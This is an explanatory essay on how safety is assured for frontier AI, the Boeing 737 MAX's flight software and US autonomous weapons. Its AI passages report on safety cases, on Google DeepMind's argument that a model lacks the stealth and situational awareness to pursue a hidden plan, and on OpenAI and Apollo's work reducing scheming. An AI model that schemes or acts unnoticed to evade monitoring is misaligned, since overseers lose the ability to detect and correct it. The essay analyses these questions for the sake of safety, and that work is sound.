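Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two early proponents of structured safety cases, point out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that outside reviewers are usually involved only periodically and mostly toward the end. They want the people writing a safety case to search for defeaters (doubts about its argument) throughout, and to record each one with its answer. Hawkins likewise has developers challenge each level of the argument before they write the next. These practices make it harder to overlook a known problem, but the people who believe in the system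 still decide which doubts are serious enough to record.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a "countercase", a complete argument that the top claim is false. Someone assigned to write one for the Nimrod would have had to ask how the aircraft could catch fire. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues similarly proposed that reviewers of AI systems read a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that using the two together would fail.

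### Safety cases for frontier AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Its researchers have since written templates and sketches for developers to adapt. One is for an inability case, in which a developer argues that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. Another is for arguing that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a safety case in 2024, and Google DeepMind has published an inability case. Both companies refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

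To make an inability argument, a developer identifies what someone would need the model to do in order to cause harm, tests the model on tasks that stand in for those steps, and argues that a model that fails the tasks could not cause the harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) presents such arguments as a departure from traditional reasoning about failures. An insulin pump is dangerous mainly when it malfunctions, but a chatbot can be dangerous by correctly answering a question about weapons.

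Google DeepMind's case concerns harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. It treats stealth (acting without being noticed) and situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances) as prerequisites for carrying out a hidden plan. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts this case and lists its defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. One is that two of the claims rest on the same kind of stand-in test, so they are not independent support. If those tests are a poor guide to real ability, both claims fail.

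Some of the defeaters remain open. The paper treats them as places where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that it will fail. It acknowledges that many would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but the adapted version also relies on safeguards.

The institute's cyberattack template has similar gaps. Feakins and colleagues criticize it for moving directly from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument between them. That claim is also too strong for any set of tests to support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine another claim, that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. The template lists a defeater, or reason to doubt the evidence, but doesn't explain whether a developer should answer it or accept the doubt as residual risk. Barrett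 and colleagues conclude that the case has failed if such a doubt is significant and the developer can't remove or reduce it. A developer therefore has to settle the question before releasing a model.

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft engineers base their confidence in an engine on decisions they made throughout its design, as well as on tests such as firing birds at it. Most AI safety cases instead begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because the developer tested it and found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues want the case to cover a model's whole life, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release.

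Other critics doubt that companies should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that the cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could present one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers are supposed to keep updating a case until the system is retired. But the Nimrod example shows that an organization can treat a safety case as paperwork.

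A safety case can also be sound but cover too little. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists addressing the wrong risks as the first danger. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A safety case that uses this definition in its top claim could succeed for a model that regularly causes smaller harms.

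Current methods can support only fairly narrow claims. A developer can show that a particular model, with particular tools and a stated amount of testing effort, failed at tasks an attacker would need it to do. The developer must also argue that the testers tried hard enough, and the claim may stop being true when someone finds a better way to prompt the model or connects it to new tools.

Evidence about safeguards has similar limits. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This supports a claim that the method greatly reduced scheming in their tests, but it doesn't show that the model is trustworthy or how likely a catastrophe is. The top claim in Feakins and colleagues' example is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact",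 and they concede that the field lacks established standards from which to derive more specific requirements. Until such standards exist, each company must decide for itself how much evidence a subclaim needs.

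## How is flight software certified, and why did the process fail on the 737 MAX?

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. In the United States, the FAA certifies designs and approves flight software as part of the aircraft rather than separately. The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in May 2017. Within two years, two had crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

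### From hazard to evidence

Certification begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft's systems do, work out how each function could fail, and rate each failure by its effect. They must consider functions that activate when they shouldn't, as well as functions that stop working. The rating sets the maximum allowed probability of the failure, which can be as low as one in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for testing to confirm.

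For software, the rating normally also decides how rigorously engineers must develop and check the code, through the five levels of DO-178C.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
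| Minor | D | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| None | E | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program lowers the nose only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level C, one test in which all three conditions hold is enough to run that instruction. Level B adds a test in which the program correctly does nothing. Level A needs at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false.

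These tests compare the code with its requirements, so level A software can still act on data from a broken sensor if its requirements tell it to. The process also depends heavily on the first rating. If engineers rate a failure's severity too low, they can use less rigorous methods, accept a higher probability of the failure, and allow a single broken part to cause it. The FAA forbids designs in which a single broken part can cause a catastrophic failure.

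A failure's severity rating often depends on how pilots are expected to respond. A failure that would destroy an aircraft if left uncorrected may be rated less severe if engineers can assume that the crew will correct it in time.

### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA delegates findings to Boeing under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays the employees who make these findings, known as authorized representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do so.

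For each part of the aircraft, Boeing submits a certification plan listing the documents that will show compliance. The FAA decides which documents to review itself and which to leave to the representatives, and it can delegate more as the project goes on. By November 2016, four months before certifying the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans. That figure comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

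Delegation puts people who know the design well in charge of checking it. In December 2015, one representative on the MAX raised the right concern, asking what would happen if a single sensor failed, but the House committee found no sign that the FAA ever heard about it. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

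An international panel of regulators and NASA experts also found that Boeing's representatives had faced undue pressure. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about the software involved in the crashes. This made it hard for the agency to notice what its delegates had left out.

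### How Boeing rated MCAS

The MAX is a version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines were too large to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed in unusual maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

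Boeing rated an unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme maneuvers. For both ratings, Boeing assumed that pilots would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which a motor keeps moving the tail surface, and would cut power to the motor. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they could do this within four seconds.

Boeing had evidence against that assumption by 2012. In a simulator test that year, one of its pilots responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognize the problem quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower rating. It recorded the slow response in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it had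 no record of giving any of them to the FAA and that it had not been required to do so.

Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would respond slowly, but rating a failure on the assumption that crews will catch it requires better evidence than one success and one simulated crash. The four-second figure was also weak. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had also omitted the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The tests therefore didn't measure how pilots would handle several problems at once, as the crews who died had to.

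Because the rating was not catastrophic, the ban on single-point failures did not apply. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, and a Bloomberg analysis found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or something else had damaged such sensors on American aircraft. Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its Air Force refueling tanker. That version used two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

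### A stronger function with the old assessment

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, the program's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, and its hazard table still listed the old limits. Boeing later told the FAA that no new evaluation was required.

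Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two executives who approved the redesign. He told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded so slowly. He had relied on his engineers, so his approval added little scrutiny of the risk.

A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later said the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary system details. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived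 the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Boeing had another chance to find the problem in June 2016, when a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. Participants at a review meeting decided that a false reading didn't call for a redesign. Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, and says its experts believed that crews could manage them using well-understood procedures. When Indonesian investigators later tested repeated activations in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot didn't counter.

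Boeing and its critics disagree about how much the FAA knew. Boeing says that it repeatedly told the agency about the expanded MCAS design and that FAA staff saw it working in flight tests. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA did not focus on it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed function. These accounts can all be true, because different FAA offices received different pieces of information and nobody put them together. The FAA had originally kept responsibility for approving two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last months before certification.

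Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the process after the first crash and found no violation of the certification rules. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general also found they had followed established processes, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The committee concluded that the rules were inadequate because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. At the least, the rules allowed a company to make a function much stronger without reconsidering how dangerous it was.

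### The FAA's decision after the first crash

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a replacement sensor that read too high. MCAS pushed the nose down until a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor. The captain's maintenance report left out this part of the flight. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

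An alert that should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and had planned to fix it in 2020.

In November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA engineers estimated that without a software fix, even with the directive in force, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of 30 years, and one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

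The House committee describes the forecast as one crash every two years, but that is the average for a fleet of thousands, and only about 240 of the aircraft were in service when the first one crashed. The forecast of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years comes to one per 9,600 aircraft-years if the risk is spread evenly. The fleet accumulated roughly 110 aircraft-years before the second crash, so the forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in that time, which may help explain why waiting for the fix seemed tolerable. But if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the same forecast meant one crash per 29 million flight hours, about 35 times the rate the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure.

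The assumption about pilots was also hard to defend. The FAA had evidence from two flights on which a false reading had triggered MCAS. One crashed, and the other landed safely with the help of an extra pilot. If half of all crews failed to respond correctly, instead of one in 100, the forecast would be 50 times higher.

On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the directive instructed, but could not move the stabilizer by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

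Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first one. He later acknowledged in written answers that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on crews by saying that pilots are part of the system. But he was not familiar with the details of the December forecast, and the FAA did not tell the committee which senior officials had seen it.

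### The evidence of commercial pressure

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, promising fuel savings of up to 15%. Boeing had been leaning toward a new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets, and within months Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Competition helps explain why Boeing had to fit large engines to an old airframe, but not why MCAS used only one sensor.

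The evidence about training is more direct. Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing made this a design objective. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing had to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on this contract alone.

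In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded a concern that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing responded that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the minutes, the name was for internal use. Boeing managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed backup to the airspeed sensors, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

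The evidence about schedule pressure is less specific. Program leaders kept a conference-room countdown clock that the general manager called an "excitement generator", but most large engineering projects have deadlines. No document in the committee's account shows that Boeing chose a single sensor or skipped the new failure analysis to save time or money. The emails show that engineers believed pilots would cope. That belief suited the company's training goal, which may be why so few people challenged it.

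The committee's report is partisan, but the international panel and the inspector general confirmed many of its main findings about certification. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times even while the agency was reviewing the redesigned aircraft. The FAA said the Senate report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

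### The 2020 law and delegation since

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots have to train in a simulator. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's authority over the stabilizer as the first three safety issues in a summary of its review.

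A month after the aircraft's return, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The agency must check the assumptions about human behavior behind a safety assessment before delegating review of that assessment. It also approves each new authorized representative, and the law penalizes supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work.

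The act also required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022. The FAA had let Boeing leave such a system off the MAX, partly because of the cost. Congress later lifted the deadline for the last two versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the fleet.

These rules address the main failures in the MAX's certification, but they work only if the FAA has enough experts to question what manufacturers tell it. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported two months after the law passed that the agency still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's representatives and was short of engineers. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, according to Shepardson (2021).

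The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorization for three years, until mid-2028. Part of this work is issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each newly built aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Since September 2025, it has allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

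## How are autonomous weapons approved, and what has the push for speed changed?

American weapons have no outside regulator like the FAA, which Boeing had to satisfy before airlines could fly the 737 MAX, even though the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, pays for a weapon, tests it, decides whether it is ready and then uses it. Congress and officials in different parts of the department provide the checks.

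The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary from one weapon to another.

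### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Suppose a soldier picks out a tank on a video feed and launches a drone that steers itself to that tank. The drone is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. If the soldier instead sends it to find and attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous. It is still autonomous if the soldier has a button to call off the attack, but it is then classed as "operator-supervised".

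Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. Neither do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only by targeting equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does

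Programs that claim an exemption must record the reason, and their weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

The definition depends on who selects the target, so it leaves out a lot of software. A program can find potential targets, rank them and recommend when to fire, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator makes the selection, even if the operator has only a few seconds to do it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated.

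### The two reviews

A weapon that isn't exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve its development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and all three officials must again approve.

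The first review looks at the design and the plans for testing it. The second requires the signers to verify seven things:

1. The weapon, its controls and the crew's training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment and obey the law of war.
2. Protections against accidents, tampering and cyberattack are in place, and someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.
3. Tests have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
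4. Operators and commanders have training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can and can't do.
5. Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and turn its functions on and off.
6. Any use of AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a legal review.

The list covers the crew as well as the machine. The first check calls for a demonstration that the crew can do its part, whereas the FAA relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS. But the directive gives no pass mark for any of the seven checks. Instead, it requires the under secretary for research to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

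The directive defines minimizing the probability and consequences of failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it means that a more important mission can justify a higher risk. Unlike British employers under the ALARP rule, the signers can stop reducing the risk once they consider it acceptable.

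A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If the military service asks, a working group will advise on whether a change is that large. Smaller changes made after the first operational tests still require new testing to show that they haven't damaged critical safety features.

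In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who sign can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the secretary must now tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration.

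Little is publicly known about how often officials have used these procedures. In October 2023, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress receives an annual report on approvals, but outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, so it could be a demanding test or a formality.

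Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but called the 2023 revision of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw mostly helpful clarifications in the revision and no major new limits.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The directive requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the military's standard for system safety, which dates from 2012. Engineers list the hazards of a system and rate each one by severity and likelihood. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

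| Likelihood | Catastrophic (such as a death) | Critical (such as a permanent partial disability) | Marginal (such as lost workdays) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

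The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the residual risk. If engineers rate the chance of a drone attacking friendly troops as occasional, the service's top acquisition official has to sign, but a program executive can sign if they rate it as remote.

In the standard's example figures, a probability of 1 in 1,000 separates "occasional" from "remote". If a program measures this per engagement, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without a failure to be 95% confident that the weapon's probability of failure is below that threshold. A program that can't run that many tests has to rely on judgment, and the people making it often work for the manager who wants the lower rating.

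Engineers can't estimate software's probability of failure from historical data, so the standard rates each software function by how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has. A function that could kill someone before anyone can intervene gets the most scrutiny, including analysis of its requirements, design and code, and detailed safety testing. A weapons program that skips this work must record the software's contribution to risk as high. This approach resembles the five levels for flight software and has the same weakness with machine learning, because an engineer can't tell which objects a neural network will mistake for a tank by reading the code that runs it.

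When engineers can't eliminate a risk, the standard also calls for reducing it to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". So schedule was a legitimate consideration in these decisions long before the recent push for speed. Requiring more senior signatures for greater risks ensures that a senior official knows about the worst ones, but that official may also want the weapon soon.

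### The independent test office

The department's main internal check on such optimism is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian post Congress created in 1983. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Engineers do most of the developmental testing of a system, while in operational testing soldiers, sailors or pilots use it in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapons program can't go beyond low-rate production until it has finished initial operational testing, and the director must approve the test plan before that testing begins.

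The director can't stop the department from fielding a weapon. The office's influence comes from telling Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and evaluates those on its oversight list. It sits on the working group that supports the senior reviews, but it does not sign them.

### The Patriot losses

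A weapon can pass its main test and still be unready for use in the field, as the Patriot air defense system was in 2003. On March 23, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. An American F-16 later fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto it. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

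The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so the system worked by the measure that mattered most to its designers.

The panel found three main shortfalls. The first was the system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio, which performed very poorly. The services had seen the same problem in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was communication. A Patriot battery could be operating largely on its own, though planners tended to assume that batteries, radar planes and ships all had the same information about what was in the sky.

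The third was that the system ran largely automatically and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, which leaves no time for discussion. In Iraq there were only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. To show by testing alone that the system would mistake a friendly aircraft less often than that, the Army would have needed about 60,000 trials without such a mistake. It would also have had to think to test for this, when the main concern was enemy missiles.

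Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, partly because the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery was put into use while communications equipment it needed to tell friend from enemy was still on its way from the United States, so the crew didn't have the fullest picture of the airspace.

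No single cause explains the losses, and the science board acknowledged that it often lacked the data to identify one. It did not find that commercial or schedule pressure was to blame. But at least two of the problems could have been detected before the war, and one had already appeared in the exercises. Anyone deciding whether the system was ready for the actual operating conditions, with many friendly aircraft in the air, would have had to address both.

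The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Pentagon's later rules reflect much of this, especially in requiring realistic tests and understandable controls. Yet a Patriot defending a base against missiles, with a crew watching, fits the first exemption in Directive 3000.09. It therefore doesn't need the senior review, even though this kind of autonomous weapon has the best-documented fatal errors.

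### Who answers for the risk in Britain

Britain has gone further in separating the people who check military safety from the people who need the equipment. After Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate the safety of military aircraft. The authority is still part of the ministry, but it doesn't buy or fly aircraft. For each aircraft type, named officers called duty holders are personally responsible for the risk to life. They must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and they must ground the aircraft if it isn't.

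An American official who accepts a serious risk may move to another job before the weapon enters service. A British duty holder is responsible for the flying itself, so it is harder for them to leave an accepted risk to someone else. But the system is designed mainly to protect crews and bystanders from accidents, and it gives less guidance on judging whether a weapon will select the right target.

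British rules are less precise about what counts as an autonomous weapon than the American directive, which lets an engineer work out whether a drone qualifies. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee criticized the government for having no operational definition of an autonomous weapon.

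### Fewer testers

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to eliminate functions that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work, and to cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| | Before | After the order | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
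| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The group that covers land warfare fell from 19 posts to 4 and later recovered only to 5. The list of programs shrank by about a third, but the total number of posts fell by half, so each post now covers about 3.8 programs instead of 3.

The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. These employees have an interest in a larger office, and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But the staff cuts are documented, and five people probably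 cannot examine land weapons as closely as 19 did.

The staff also worried that the military services might use a faster route for buying weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational tests. The laws that require the office's oversight apply mainly to major programs. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether explicit requirements are needed for other programs. Many autonomous weapons are small, cheap drones, which are less likely than a fighter jet to count as a major program.

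### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memo setting out an AI strategy for the whole department (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. The memo covers programs that summarize reports as well as programs that select targets, and his comparison may well be right for the former but wrong for the latter.

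Investigators had to infer the pressure at Boeing from contracts and emails, but Hegseth stated the priority openly, as an instruction. That is good evidence that competition has changed what the department asks of its officials. The reviews are secret, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether competition has also led officials to approve an unready weapon.

Three changes in the memo matter for readiness decisions. The department's AI office must arrange contracts that allow the latest AI models to be used within 30 days of their public release. Projects' speed in deploying AI must be reported monthly. The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth also named testing and certification among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", which could mean doing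 the tests faster or doing fewer of them.

The 30-day target applies to models in general, and most of their uses don't involve firing weapons. If the department did put such a model in an autonomous weapon, it would have to decide at each replacement whether the new algorithms were substantially different. Two successive models from the same company can behave quite differently, so the answer would often be yes, and the weapon would need both senior reviews again. The department would then have to complete the reviews very quickly, use an older model, or decide that the new one was similar enough.

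The board's power makes the legal status of each safeguard much more important. Initial operational testing of major programs is required by statute, so the board can't waive it. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, and under it only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The memo doesn't mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could set that review aside.

In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, with standard methods for testing it.

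### The cases for and against speed

The Pentagon argues that delay also kills people. A base without a defense against drones remains in danger while that defense is under review, and counts of accidents caused by the new weapon leave out soldiers harmed during the wait. When Hegseth issued a directive on counter-drone weapons in October 2026, a spokesperson said the responsible task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The White House adds that rival countries are adopting autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. In a 2018 paper, the government also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians.

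Fast updates can also improve safety. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that misbehaves. Correcting the Patriot's criteria for radar-homing missiles within days of the Tornado's loss would have been worthwhile, if the Army had been able to do it.

This argument is strongest for defensive weapons supervised by a crew, which are already exempt from the senior review. For those weapons, the delays that frustrate Hegseth must come mostly from other causes, such as contracting and ordinary acquisition rules. For a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own, the benefit of fielding it sooner is less certain and a mistake can do more harm.

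Senator Ruben Gallego set out the critics' case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the president's order. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose access to bases in an allied country after an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Ordinary safety analysis handles deliberate manipulation badly because it treats failures as accidents with some probability. An enemy who finds a pattern that makes a drone attack the wrong vehicle can use it repeatedly. Gallego asked what analysis the department had done of such risks, but he offered no evidence in the letter that any particular weapon was unsafe.

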